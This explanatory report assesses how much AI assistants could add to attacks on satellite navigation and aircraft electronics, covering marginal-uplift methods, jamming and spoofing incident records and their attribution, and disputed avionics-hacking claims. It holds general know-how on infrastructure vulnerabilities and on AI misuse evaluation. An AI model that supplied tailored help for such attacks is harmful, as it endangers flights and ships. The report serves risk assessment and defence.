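# How much AI assistants add to attacks on transport and navigation systems

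## Marginal uplift, satellite navigation and avionics: the basic ideas

Marginal uplift is how much an AI model increases a person's ability to cause harm, compared with what that person could do without it. People who assess AI risks use the term mostly about biological weapons and hacking, but it applies just as well to disrupting satellite navigation or tampering with aircraft electronics. The public record in those fields, meaning everything that anyone can lawfully find, is already large. In September 2001, the US Department of Transportation released an assessment of how the Global Positioning System (GPS) could be disrupted, accidentally or deliberately. The question is what a chatbot's answer adds when the weaknesses of satellite navigation have been in print for a quarter of a century.

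AI assistants may add nothing to attacks on transport and navigation systems, or they may add a good deal, since a fact published in a technical report can still be hard for a particular person to find, understand and use. Measuring what they add requires comparing what a person can achieve with an AI model against a baseline of what the same person could achieve without one, using search engines, published literature, forums and bought goods. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same baseline, counting only the advantage that a determined user gains over open documents, search engines and ordinary software.

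### What satellite navigation does, and how it fails

Global navigation satellite systems (GNSS) are constellations of satellites that broadcast precisely timed radio signals. The United States runs GPS, Russia runs GLONASS, China runs BeiDou and the European Union runs Galileo. A receiver picks up signals from several satellites at once and compares their arrival times to compute its position and the time.

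Airliners use satellite positioning to follow routes, to warn crews of high ground and to tell air traffic control where they are. Ships broadcast their satellite-derived position, speed and heading to one another and to the centres that manage busy waterways. Railways use satellite positioning in systems that keep trains apart, bus companies use it to track their fleets, and drivers use it to find their way. The least visible use is timing. The Volpe Center, the Department of Transportation's research arm, has noted that networks use GPS to set their clocks, so a disruption could affect sectors unrelated to navigation, such as finance and banking.

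Satellite navigation depends on a very faint signal. The satellites orbit about 20,000 kilometres up, and by the time their transmissions reach the ground, almost any nearby radio source is stronger. Buildings block the signals, the upper atmosphere distorts them, and faulty communications equipment accidentally interferes with them. The civilian signals are also open by design, and US policy guarantees manufacturers the technical information they need to build receivers. That openness made satellite navigation cheap and universal, but it also meant the form of a genuine civilian signal was never secret.

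Deliberate interference comes in two kinds. Jamming drowns out the satellite signals, so that a receiver loses its position or time. Spoofing sends false satellite signals, so that a receiver reports a wrong position or time. A jammed receiver usually shows the crew that something is missing, but a spoofed one may keep displaying a position that looks normal. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, lists these symptoms of spoofing: positions that disagree with one another, clock shifts, an implausible difference between groundspeed and airspeed, and false terrain alarms.

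Neither kind of interference takes control of the aircraft. Franklin (2026), in *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing*, a briefing for airline crews on EASA's website, stresses that the aircraft stays fully controllable and that the burden falls on the crew, who have to work out whether the fault lies in their own equipment or in the airspace around them, sometimes in bad weather or heavy traffic. They can also navigate with other systems, including inertial systems, which track the aircraft's own movement, and radio beacons on the ground. Interference is a hazard mainly because it removes a margin of safety and can do so for many aircraft at once.

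Avionics are the electronic systems of an aircraft, including navigation, communication and flight instruments. The satellite receiver is one of these systems. Jamming and spoofing affect the receiver from outside, by radio, whereas tampering means altering the equipment or its software, which mostly requires physical access. The two kinds of attack therefore have very different requirements, and an estimate of uplift for one is of little use in estimating it for the other.

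In the mid-1990s the US government planned to make GPS the sole source of radio guidance for aircraft by 2010. A presidential commission saw that this would create a single point of failure, and a directive of May 1998 assigned the Department of Transportation to study the problem. The Volpe Center's report covered how GPS could be disrupted, how that would affect transport safety and what to do about it. The people it identified as possible sources of deliberate interference ranged from terrorists to drivers dodging road tolls and citizens who object to being tracked. According to Aviation Today's *How Vulnerable Is GPS* (2001), security concerns within the government delayed the report's release for many months, until public demand forced it. The department then accepted the report's recommendations and committed to keeping backup systems. Officials had decided to publish after weighing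 what the report might teach an attacker against how it would help everyone else. Any chatbot that discusses the subject today therefore starts from a public record that governments had good reasons to help write.

### Two questions that are easily mistaken for uplift

Testers find out whether a model can produce harmful text by red-teaming, which means trying to provoke it into doing so. Vaccaro and colleagues object that these exercises end as soon as the harmful content appears, and nobody checks whether a user could act on it or would have got just as far with a web search. They want evaluators to ask instead, "Does the model meaningfully increase the harmful actions users can perform?" Evaluators can't answer that by reading transcripts, because the answer depends on the user as well as the model.

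How alarming a text sounds is poor evidence of how much uplift it provides. A chatbot that summarises the official account of a jammed flight is dealing with a grave subject but adds almost nothing to anyone's abilities. But an explanation of an ordinary engineering concept, which no filter would flag, may let someone who is stuck carry on.

### What an attacker needs besides information

Besides information, an attacker needs equipment, access to the target or to a place from which to reach it, and skill, including tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and find hard to write down. The attacker also needs an opportunity, the willingness to go through with the attack, and the ability to avoid detection for long enough. A chatbot cannot provide physical access, but it can supply information directly, substitute for some skill, and perhaps increase willingness by making the attack look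 easier.

An answer therefore helps an attacker only to the extent that a lack of information or skill is holding them back. Suppose an attempt succeeds only if the attacker knows enough (probability *k*) and every other requirement is met (probability *r*). If the two are independent, the chance of success is *k* × *r*.

| Attacker | *k* without the model | *k* with the model | *r* | Chance of success |
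|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice with no equipment or access | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.02 | from 0.2% to 1% |
| Novice who happens to have both | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | from 5% to 25% |
| Specialist | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.50 | from 47.5% to 49.5% |

The model multiplies both novices' chances by five, which adds less than one percentage point for the first and twenty for the second. The specialist is by far the most dangerous of the three but gains almost nothing. If *r* is zero, even the best answer makes no difference.

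Real attackers differ in the same way. A state that interferes with satellite navigation has its own engineers, transmitters and doctrine, and very probably does not need a chatbot. A professional in radio or aircraft maintenance may save some hours by using one. A criminal who wants to hide a vehicle from its owner cares only about the result, and if he buys a finished device, he does not need the skill to build it. Novices have the most to learn from a model, but they are also the most likely to lack everything else on the list, so a large effect on novices in a test does not translate directly into a large effect on real attacks. The greater worry is people who lack only knowledge, and nobody knows how many of them there are.

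The same reasoning applies to a whole population of attackers. Risk modellers break the expected yearly harm into four factors: how many people are trying, how often each tries, how likely each step of an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a success does. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), the report of a workshop on such methods, describes cyberattack models that estimate AI's effect on each factor separately. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) names three of the possible effects: "efficacy uplift" for better odds per attack, "volume uplift" for more attacks, and "target uplift" for the ability to attack larger and better defended victims. In navigation, an AI assistant that taught no one anything new about jamming but persuaded more people to try it would increase the expected harm without changing the odds of each attempt.

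### How an answer can add something when no fact in it is new

Someone with a grievance and no plan must first find an idea among an enormous number of possible actions, most of them useless to him. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, used the term "attention hazard" for the risk that pointing to an especially potent idea, even one that is already "known", shortens this search. His argument applies to newspapers and official warnings as much as to chatbots, and he added that clumsy attempts to suppress a subject often draw attention to it. It would be odd to hold an assistant to a standard that no library meets, but an assistant can rank ideas by their usefulness to the person asking, which a library does not do with its books.

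The second way is by explaining. Engineers write much of the literature on navigation security for other engineers, and readers without the mathematics get little from it. A model can restate a paper at whatever level the reader needs, and keep restating it until they understand. In the terms of the table above, this raises *k* for novices but not for specialists.

AI assistants can also help with synthesis, which means assembling scattered public facts into a usable whole. The claim that "it's all on the internet anyway" is weakest here, because the facts may all be public without anyone having published them in assembled form. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that investigators for the US Congress drew information on other kinds of attack from four chatbots. The investigators said the information was not new, but the chatbots put it together within hours, when they would have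 expected it to take weeks or months. Saving time is a real gain to an attacker, though a smaller one than a capability he could never have had, since a patient person could assemble the same information without AI.

Troubleshooting may matter more than any of these. Most written instructions leave out what to do when something goes wrong, and beginners mostly fail at that point and give up. An adviser who can respond to a description of the failure comes closer to replacing tacit knowledge than any document can. A model can also tailor its answer to one person's circumstances, while a published source covers the general case. Both troubleshooting and tailoring depend on a conversation, so counting the facts in a single reply won't measure either one.

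These are possibilities, and experiments are needed to show how much each contributes. Vaccaro and colleagues list the mechanisms slightly differently (supplying information a person lacks, speeding up what he could do anyway, suggesting approaches he would not have thought of) and call for studies that tell them apart. A model can also make its user less effective. A confident wrong answer wastes his time, and he may not check it even if he would have checked a textbook's. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that the word "uplift" implies an improvement, whereas the statisticians' term "treatment effect" also allows for no change or a loss.

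### Where the idea came from, and how evaluators use it now

The current vocabulary comes from a dispute among researchers and governments in 2023 and early 2024 over whether developers should release the weights of their models, the numerical parameters that let anyone run and modify a model on their own machines. Such a release is irreversible, and opponents cited the risks of bioweapons, scams and disinformation. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) recounts that an earlier policy brief had urged people to consider the marginal risk of open models, meaning the risk they add compared with closed models or older technology. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turned that suggestion into a procedure.

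A framework for assessing marginal uplift, adapted from threat modelling in computer security, has six steps. The analyst (1) names the threat, including the attackers and their resources; (2) describes the risk that exists without open models; (3) describes the existing defences; (4) presents evidence of what the models add; (5) considers how hard the addition would be to defend against; and (6) states the assumptions. For satellite navigation, the second and third steps are unusually easy because aviation authorities already track interference and publish countermeasures, but the fourth is hard.

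Kapoor and colleagues then checked seven published studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. They said this did not make the studies wrong, only unable to show an increased risk by themselves. Typically, a study lacked a comparison with the internet. A model might give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but the internet did too, so a study that tested only the model could not show what it had added. A summary of the work published by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) called one such study, from MIT, "a cautionary tale".

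Their individual verdicts date from early 2024. For instance, they judged the marginal risk from automated discovery of software flaws to be low, because they knew of no malicious user who had managed it with an open model and thought defenders had the better tools. Two years later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* described AI agents that find previously unknown flaws in software. The method has held up much better than the findings, though its inventors admitted that it offers no way to weigh a model's benefits against the added risk and covers only threats that somebody has already thought of.

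The choice of baseline deserves more argument than it usually gets. Kapoor and colleagues allowed for several, including a comparison of open models with closed ones. Comparing a model with its rivals makes sense when deciding whether to release it, but is risky as a general habit. If every developer did this, each could truthfully report an uplift near zero while all their models together made attackers much more capable. A baseline without any AI model avoids this problem, and modellers have adopted something close to it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts from attackers who make negligible or no use of AI, though such attackers are getting harder to find.

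AI developers now refer to marginal uplift in their safety policies, but they define and measure it differently. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company whose thresholds depend on "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)", and criticizes it for never saying how much uplift is material. Vaccaro and colleagues found similar phrases at OpenAI ("meaningful counterfactual assistance") and Anthropic ("significantly help"), but the methods of measurement were too different to compare. The word "uplift" itself has several meanings. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, the research institute RAND uses it for any gain in human performance from access to AI, the UK's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) has reserved it for help to bad actors, and OpenAI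 has used it for the improvement of one model over another. A claim that a chatbot gives "no significant uplift" to someone planning to jam a receiver therefore means little until its author says who the person is, what they had to begin with, and how large a gain would have counted as significant.

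## Recorded jamming and spoofing: who did it and what happened

Airline crews, aviation authorities and radio regulators have logged jamming and spoofing on a very large scale since 2022, and in many cases they know or suspect who was responsible. Their records provide a rough check on how much an AI assistant could add, because they show who interferes and, sometimes, whether a lack of knowledge was holding them back. But the incident counts can easily mislead, as published totals for 2024 alone range from about 6,000 to more than 430,000.

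### Counting interference

The oldest way to record interference is to collect pilots' reports. A crew that loses its satellite position, or gets an implausible one, files a report, which the airline may pass on to the national authority. These reports describe what happened in the cockpit, which remote monitoring cannot do, but they miss most interference. *GNSS Vulnerabilities and Emerging Threats* (Berz, 2026) compares pilots' reports with the interference that monitoring systems detected from December 2025 to May 2026, using what appear to be Polish data. Berz is head of navigation at EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic management across Europe, and presented the comparison at a workshop of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation. Pilots had reported between 2.6% and 8.1% of the detected events, depending on the month.

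Guidance published by EASA lets airlines skip reports of jamming that had no effect on safety, because analysts learn little from each additional report and someone has to process it. Airlines should still report every case of spoofing, and any jamming that led to a diversion, an abandoned approach or a request for steering instructions from controllers. A fall in reported jamming may therefore mean only that more airlines have stopped reporting it.

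Aircraft broadcasts avoid this problem, since nobody has to file anything. Almost every airliner transmits its position about twice a second through ADS-B, a system meant for air traffic control and nearby aircraft, and volunteers with ground receivers share what they pick up. Each aircraft also broadcasts a grade from 0 to 11 for how far others can trust its position. A grade of 11 means the position is within 7.5 metres of the truth, and 0 means it may be off by more than 20 nautical miles. EASA sets the threshold between good and bad grades at 7. To screen out faulty equipment, it counts a bad grade as a sign of jamming only if the aircraft had a good signal earlier in the flight and several others in the same area have the same trouble. It then ranks airspace regions by the share of the day's aircraft affected, averaged over a week or a month. To find spoofing, EASA looks for consecutive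 positions too far apart for any aircraft to have flown between them in the time.

In the week to 25 November 2026, the region around Ankara topped EASA's ranking, followed by the Emirates, Yangon, Lahore and Jeddah. The Baltic, which features prominently in European headlines on the subject, was not in the top five.

ADS-B data can reveal spoofing only where airliners fly and receivers pick up their broadcasts. Lo, Liu and colleagues, in *Global Incidents of Aviation Spoofing in 2024-2025*, found spoofing near the border between India and Pakistan almost every day from mid-2024. It disappeared from their data in late April and early May 2025, when the two countries' air forces were fighting. The researchers, who run a public interference map at Stanford, think the most likely reason is that airlines had left the area. An ADS-B count can therefore fall as the interference gets worse. Large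 parts of Russia have few ground stations and little foreign traffic, so an unknown amount of spoofing there is missing from the map. ADS-B also reflects only one of the several signals that navigation satellites broadcast, and a spoofed aircraft does not broadcast its true position.

The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, pools flight data from participating airlines. AIN (2025) reports that losses of GPS signal in these data increased by 220% between 2021 and 2024. A receiver that has accepted a false signal may not register a loss, so the increase probably reflects jamming more than spoofing.

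Other groups have compiled totals using their own methods. OpsGroup, an association of pilots, dispatchers and controllers, tracks spoofing worldwide, and The Irish Times' *You can no longer fully trust your onboard systems* (2025) gives OpsGroup's daily averages. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ cites an industry total for jamming and spoofing together. Six countries around the Baltic Sea counted affected flights in their region for a report to ICAO, and Defence Matters has published the exact figures from that report.

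| Count | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| EASA, as cited in Aviation Week | Reported spoofing events | About 6,000 in 2024 |
| OpsGroup, in The Irish Times | Spoofed flights, worldwide | About 200 a day in early 2024, then about 900 a day in the second quarter |
| Industry data, cited by RTÉ | Jamming and spoofing incidents | More than 430,000 in 2024 |
| IATA, reported by AIN | Losses of GPS signal in airlines' data | Up 220% from 2021 to 2024 |
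| Six Baltic-region states, in Defence Matters | Flights with any interference, in that region | 122,607 from January to April 2025 |

The six states' total is roughly 1,000 flights a day in one part of Europe, more than OpsGroup's worldwide average in the spring of 2024. It is higher partly because interference grew in the meantime and partly because the states counted jamming as well as spoofing, and jamming is far more common. EASA and EUROCONTROL's *European Aviation Action Plan for Ensuring Safe Operations during GNSS Interferences* (2026) reports that countries apply different criteria for interference and so issue inconsistent warnings to pilots.

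The smallest number in the table, 6,000 spoofing events, has had the most attention, but it is second-hand. Aviation Week's *Spoofing* quotes Simon Innocent, a manager at the avionics maker Honeywell, as saying that EASA had reported 6,000 spoofing events in 2024, a quarter of them on approach. RNTF's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026), a summary of the same article by the Resilient Navigation and Timing Foundation, which campaigns for backups to GPS, gives the year as 2025. Innocent added that actual events are believed to be 50 times as frequent, which would mean 300,000 a year and a reporting rate of 2%, slightly below the bottom of Berz's range. Honeywell sells protection against spoofing and Innocent named no source for the multiplier, but the multiplier is at least the right order of magnitude.

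About 1,500 of the events, a quarter of the total, happened on approach. This number matters more for safety than the total does, because an aircraft on approach is low and close to other aircraft. The true share may be smaller, since crews have much more reason to report a false position while descending to a runway than one that lasted ten minutes in the cruise.

### States and their armed forces

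Spoofing was generally not a problem for airlines before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, according to Aviation Week. Crews over the Middle East began to report many false positions from about August 2023, and OpsGroup's daily average more than quadrupled between the first and second quarters of 2024. The magazine also mentions interference in India in 2024 and 2025, and in the Caribbean near Venezuela in late 2025. Innocent told the magazine that almost every flight from Europe to the Middle East or Asia now encounters some interference.

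Most of the spoofers seem to be targeting something other than airliners. A spoofed airliner broadcasts the false position it receives, so the ADS-B archive preserves a trace of what the transmitter was sending, and Lo and colleagues used those traces to guess at the intended target. At several places in Russia, the false tracks match the size and speed of a cruise missile's or fixed-wing drone's flight and are much too slow for a cruising airliner. In Myanmar the tracks are far smaller, which fits the consumer drones that opponents of the military government fly. Along the border between India and Pakistan they fall in between, which suggests small military drones.

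This is an inference about targets, and it identifies the operator only indirectly, since anyone who wants to stop the drones of Myanmar's rebels is presumably on the government's side. The spoofing there continued during and after the March 2025 earthquake, when foreign rescue teams needed satellite navigation, so whoever ran it either did not think of that need or did not care.

The evidence about the Baltic is stronger because several kinds of it agree. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Sweden told ICAO that interference had affected flights by 365 airlines in the first four months of 2025. In April it affected an average of 27.4% of flights, and GPS World's *123,000 flights disrupted by GNSS jamming* gives a figure of more than 40% for some areas. The six states traced the sources to Kaliningrad, St Petersburg, Smolensk and Rostov, all in Russia. Flight data alone could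 not establish those locations, since they show only where aircraft lost the signal. But the region's radio regulators also monitor the interference, and Latvia's Civil Aviation Agency says the authorities in a joint European project followed the measurement protocols of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN body that coordinates the use of radio frequencies.

Lithuania's regulator counted 5 sources of interference in the Kaliningrad region in March 2025 and 31 by October. Ten EU governments cited those numbers in *Global Navigation Satellite Systems (GNSS) jamming and spoofing* (2025), a paper circulated as a Council of the European Union document. The paper first says that this increase and a similar one near St Petersburg "suggest the presence of a structured and centrally managed capability", but a few paragraphs later it states as fact that Russia "built" a permanent,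 centrally controlled infrastructure. The count supports the more cautious wording better, since a regulator can locate a transmitter by radio but cannot see who controls it. Still, 31 transmitters in a heavily militarised Russian exclave are hard to explain without the involvement of the Russian state.

ICAO's Council took up the six states' paper in June 2025. On 3 October the Assembly, which includes all member states, endorsed the Council's finding that the interference infringed the Chicago Convention, the treaty on civil aviation. ICAO (2025) announced that it had condemned both Russia and North Korea. The ITU's Radio Regulations Board "again urged" Russia to end any harmful interference with satellite navigation. The Sunday Guardian reports that Moscow denies jamming its neighbours. The ICAO vote was political and relied on evidence from the complainants, so it gives their measurements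 more authority but doesn't verify them. Even so, the claim that the interference comes from Russian territory is about as well supported as any attribution in this field.

The purpose of the interference is less clear. Russia has an obvious defensive reason to jam, since Ukrainian drones navigate by satellite. Todd Humphreys, who directs the Radionavigation Laboratory at the University of Texas at Austin, accepts this explanation for much of the activity but not for Kaliningrad or the Estonian border. In the laboratory's *Interference in European Skies* (2025), he argues that interference so far from the front is more likely to be offensive. The distance gives his argument some support, but Ukrainian forces have since attacked a ship in the Gulf of Finland, so Russia may have something to defend in the Baltic too.

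The dispute over purpose does not affect how much an AI assistant would add, because a government that can set up dozens of transmitters in six months already has the necessary knowledge.

### The North Sea and the Baltic in November 2026

In two recent events, the attribution went well beyond the evidence. On Monday 9 November 2026, at about 6 p.m., dozens of aircraft near Amsterdam's Schiphol airport lost GPS for around 20 minutes. *Dozens of planes lose GPS near Schiphol in jamming attack* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that seven of them had navigation problems while landing. A KLM crew told controllers that both of their aircraft's GPS systems had failed. All seven aircraft landed safely with help from the ground.

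The American data analyst John Wiseman traced the interference to a spot in the North Sea north of the island of Texel. His analysis put the source at about sea level, according to Hart van Nederland's *Tientallen vliegtuigen verloren gps-signaal boven Schiphol* (2026), which would fit a ship. Six Russian-flagged ships were in the area, three of them in an arms convoy with a naval escort. No other evidence of who was responsible has been made public. Dutch air traffic control called jamming "plausible", but nobody has established that any of the six ships caused the interference. The Dutch inspectorate for digital infrastructure is still investigating.

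RNTF's *Likely Russian Naval Jamming Hits Netherlands* (2026) used the same evidence to go further, naming Russian naval vessels as the apparent source. It also described the incident as the first time in memory that jamming had reached so far west of Kaliningrad, which is hard to reconcile with Gore-Langton's statement that it was the second large jamming attack on Dutch airspace that year. A Russian ship is the best available guess, but a location estimate and a list of who was nearby would not be enough to prove it in court.

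A longer episode followed the next week, from 21 to 23 November, when interference spread over eastern Sweden, the Åland islands and the Gulf of Finland. The flight-tracking service Flightradar24 estimated that 40 to 50% of flights to and from Stockholm's Arlanda airport had trouble with GPS. The Swedish air navigation service said there had been no problems over Arlanda and air traffic control had remained safe, while the country's transport agency called the episode serious and probably the first of its kind. *I Sverige registrerede man store mængder GPS-jamming i weekenden* (Andersen, 2026) quotes both agencies. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because an aircraft that broadcasts a bad position grade is included in Flightradar24's count even if its crew lands normally by other means.

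EASA's ranking gives yet another picture of the same weekend. Its list of 43 regions for the week to 25 November includes Finland's, in seventeenth place, but none from Sweden. A likely explanation is that EASA averages over a whole week and a whole region, and Sweden's airspace extends far beyond Stockholm.

Swedish specialists ruled out a natural cause such as a solar storm, but the transport agency declined to blame any state because it lacked proof. ForUA's *Росія могла влаштувати GPS-блокаду в Балтійському регіоні, щоб залякати сусідів* (2026), relaying Finnish and Swedish media, notes that the interference coincided with a Ukrainian drone strike on the Russian cargo ship Sparta II in the Gulf of Finland on 21 November. Johannes Riber, a captain in the Danish navy, suspects Russia of a show of strength. An analyst cited in Katola's *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November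 waves* (2026) thinks the signal over Stockholm came from a ship that had switched off its tracker. These suspicions are reasonable, but Swedish officials have confirmed none of them, and Andersen's article calls the source unknown.

Both November events should therefore be listed as "suspected state". Neither looks like the work of an amateur, because both covered a large area and the Baltic one lasted a long time.

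### Drivers, thieves and a university laboratory

ICAO says that "many occurrences are unrelated" to conflict zones, in a paper reproduced in RNTF's *ICAO* (2025). Aerospace Innovations interviewed an analyst who has seen interference in Hong Kong, Mexico and parts of the United States.

In one well-documented case, in August 2012, an agent of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US radio regulator, traced interference at Newark airport in New Jersey to a driver's company truck. The driver had got a jammer to stop his employer from tracking him, and it interfered with a satellite-based landing system that the airport was testing. A year later, the FCC proposed a penalty of $31,875. Investigators had earlier taken about two months to trace interference at the same airport in late 2009, also to a passing driver with a jammer.

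The driver had no interest in aircraft and did not need to understand satellite navigation. The device did all the technical work, so a chatbot could not have added to his technical ability. A chatbot might have reduced the harm if he had asked one beforehand and learned what else the device would affect and how the FCC responds.

Thieves buy jammers for much the same reason. The FBI warned American companies in 2014 that cargo thieves were using jammers to hide stolen loads from the owners' tracking systems. These thieves do not need advice on how a jammer works, though they may need it on other things, such as which lorry to follow and where to sell its load.

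Unlike jamming, some of the early spoofing depended on the knowledge of the people who did it. In June 2012 Humphreys and his students demonstrated spoofing for the US Department of Homeland Security at White Sands, in New Mexico. Congress had just told regulators to open American airspace to civilian drones, and the team wanted to know whether false satellite signals could mislead one. The signals made a hovering drone drop towards the ground until a safety pilot took over. A year later the group repeated the exercise on a 65-metre yacht in the Mediterranean, with the owner's consent, to find out whether a ship's crew would notice. The yacht left its course while the displays on the bridge showed it holding steady, and no alarm sounded.

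Specialists with years of research behind them carried out both demonstrations. At that time, few people had the knowledge and skill to mislead a moving vehicle, and an assistant that gave others that ability would provide real uplift. Whether the ability is still as rare is disputed. Ben Mohr of Honeywell told Aviation Week that non-state actors now have access to "pretty inexpensive systems", and RNTF calls spoofing easy for states and others alike. Neither describes a case in which a private person used spoofing to mislead an airliner. If spoofing equipment becomes as easy to buy as a jammer, attackers will need less knowledge and a chatbot will contribute less, but the danger will be greater.

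### What interference has done to flights and ships

Most interference makes extra work for the crew. The more serious trouble comes from systems that use the satellite position without the crew's involvement. The clearest case is the terrain warning, which compares the aircraft's position with a map of the ground. If the position is false, it may signal the crew to climb immediately when there is no mountain nearby. Pilots learn to obey at once because a real warning leaves only seconds to react. But an aircraft that climbs without clearance may enter the path of another, and a crew that has had many false alarms may hesitate at a real one.

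EASA and EUROCONTROL list such uncoordinated climbs among the side effects that controllers now see, along with aircraft straying from their route or height and more frequent requests for steering by radar. In very severe cases, interference has also disrupted the flights that check the accuracy of ground beacons, which are the backup for satellite navigation.

Some receivers do not recover in flight after jamming or spoofing, and GPS World notes that faults can persist until landing. ICAO warned operators over the North Atlantic, where jamming is rare, because aircraft were arriving from the east with navigation systems that had never recovered. Aviation Week reports that these faults add to the workload of crews and controllers there, far from the original transmitter. They also complicate the statistics, because one encounter over the Black Sea may cause problems in three countries' airspace.

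Interference also makes some flights divert or abandon their approach. During the November interference in northern Europe, a Finnair flight descending to Kuopio, in Finland, had to climb away after losing its guidance. According to Katola, it then approached from another direction and landed on time, which is roughly how a backup should work. Peter Wijninga, a Dutch defence analyst quoted by Gore-Langton, thinks the real danger would be a coordinated attack that also cut pilots off from air traffic control, which has not happened.

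Ships have less help, since no controller directs them in open water. On 10 May 2025 the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in the Red Sea near Jeddah. The maritime data company Windward attributed the grounding to interference, because the positions broadcast by the ship and many others in the area had jumped implausibly beforehand. The jumps are good evidence that the ship received false positions, but weaker evidence that these caused the grounding, since a crew also has radar, charts and a view from the window, and tracking data cannot show how the officers on watch used them. In the paper circulated by the Council of the European Union, ten EU governments say that interference has also affected land transport, mobile networks, radio and television.

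Deaths are the hardest consequence to attribute to interference. RNTF writes that people have already died from it, but names no accident. The crash of Azerbaijan Airlines flight 8243 on 25 December 2024 shows the difficulty. The aircraft was bound for Grozny, in southern Russia, while Russian forces were defending the area against drones. The crew reported that they had lost GPS and could not land there. The aircraft was then struck from outside and crashed near Aktau, in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people on board. Kazakh investigators found holes in the fuselage from foreign objects, and in October 2025 President Putin acknowledged that Russian air defence missiles had exploded close to the aircraft.

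The jamming and the missiles were thus part of the same military operation, but the missile damage, not the jamming, disabled the aircraft. The loss of GPS made the approach harder and may have kept the flight in dangerous airspace for longer. A count of deaths "involving GPS interference" could include all 38, even though the interference may have caused none of them.

### Flights are a poor measure of attackers

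Most recorded interference came from actors who didn't need a chatbot's help. States already had the knowledge, drivers and thieves bought ready-made devices, and the Texas researchers were advancing the field themselves. Several of these cases also predate chatbots, so an individual with a jammer could already cause more than trivial interference without AI.

How reassuring this is depends on whether we count flights or the people responsible. The totals above are mostly of flights, and a single powerful transmitter can affect thousands of them. Lithuania's regulator knew of only five sources in the Kaliningrad region in March 2025, during the four months when interference affected 122,607 flights. To estimate uplift, we need the number of people who attempt attacks, which may be very small even when many flights are affected.

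Detection methods bias the record further towards interference by states. Interference shows up in EASA's ranking if it affects several aircraft in one area and lasts long enough to move a weekly average. A jammer in a passing truck rarely does either. The one at Newark was discovered because it happened to disturb a monitored, fixed receiver on the ground. There may be thousands of such drivers, but they would barely change a map of the world's interference.

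Failed attempts leave even less evidence. If someone read about spoofing, could not follow the mathematics and gave up, no aircraft was affected and there was nothing to report. A patient, well-informed assistant might help exactly this kind of person, but incident statistics can't be used to count them. The statistics also wouldn't show whether an assistant had helped someone who succeeded, because a position grade or a pilot's report records only the effect of a signal and not how the sender learned to produce it.

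## Avionics tampering: security research, official warnings and insider sabotage

Outsiders cannot monitor an aircraft's internal networks, so tampering with avionics leaves nothing like the traces of jamming and spoofing that volunteers can collect with ground receivers. There has also been very little tampering to record. Neither *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2020) nor *Aviation Cybersecurity* (July 2026), both from GAO, the investigative agency of the US Congress, mentions any reports of a successful cyberattack on avionics. The evidence consists mostly of disputed claims by security researchers, government warnings and rare prosecutions of airline employees.

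GAO's statement is narrower than it seems. It excludes physical sabotage, and it must exclude satellite spoofing too, because spoofers have fed false positions to the avionics of many thousands of flights. It also covers only attacks that someone noticed and reported. Smithsonian magazine's *Will Your Airliner Get Hacked?* goes further and states that no hacker has ever penetrated an airliner's avionics, which nobody can know.

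Few people outside the industry get to examine avionics for security flaws. In 2020 GAO criticised the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American airliners, for having no guidance on independent security testing of new designs. FAA staff relied on the manufacturer to point out weaknesses in the system diagrams instead of searching for them themselves. The FAA accepted five of GAO's six recommendations and rejected the one about periodic independent tests of aircraft already in service. By July 2026 GAO was satisfied with how the FAA certifies aircraft, provided that the FAA finalised a rule it had proposed in August 2024 to turn its case-by-case security conditions into standing requirements. The absence of known attacks is still weaker evidence of security than it would be for a system that outsiders test every day.

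### What Chris Roberts told the FBI

On 15 April 2015 Chris Roberts, the founder of a Denver security company, posted a message from a United Airlines flight suggesting that he might interfere with its systems. FBI agents met him at the airport in Syracuse, New York, and seized his computers. Las Vegas Review-Journal's *FBI* (2015) describes the bureau's subsequent search warrant application. According to the FBI, Roberts had said in interviews in February and March that he had broken into airliners' entertainment systems 15 to 20 times between 2011 and 2014. On one flight, he had supposedly also made an engine climb, which moved the aircraft sideways.

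Roberts replied that the FBI had taken one paragraph out of many long discussions. He told agents that he had not hacked the April flight, but they reported signs of tampering around his seat.

Boeing said that its entertainment systems are isolated from flight and navigation systems. John Craig, its chief engineer for cabin and network systems, told Smithsonian magazine that information flows only from the navigation system to the passengers' screens, so the flight controls would not have accepted a command from the cabin. The magazine also said that fixed-wing aircraft cannot travel sideways, but this objection is weaker because uneven thrust does make an aircraft swing to one side.

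The FBI's specialists believed that Roberts could get into entertainment systems "and possibly the flight control systems", and thought it unsafe to let him leave the airport with his equipment. But Claims Journal (2015) quoted an unnamed senior law enforcement official as saying there was no credible information that anyone could reach the flight controls from the entertainment system. The two views are compatible, since agents may reasonably seize a laptop as a precaution against something they think unlikely. The affidavit is evidence of what Roberts said, but it doesn't show that any aircraft responded as he described.

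The affair drew attention to a more serious disagreement about how well the isolation works. GAO had reported that April that four cybersecurity experts thought hackers could breach the firewalls between cabin and cockpit, like any other software. Jon Haass of Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University agreed that this was possible in principle, but said it would take expert skill and a sufficiently vulnerable network. He considered the risk too low for passengers to worry about. Some aircraft avoid the problem by using entirely separate wiring for the two networks, but Haass was not sure that all of them do.

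Other researchers complained of being ignored. Claims Journal's *Hacker Case Points to Deeper Plane Safety Issues* (2015) quotes Jonathan Butts, a former US Air Force researcher, who had told manufacturers about weaknesses in aircraft components six months earlier and heard little or nothing back.

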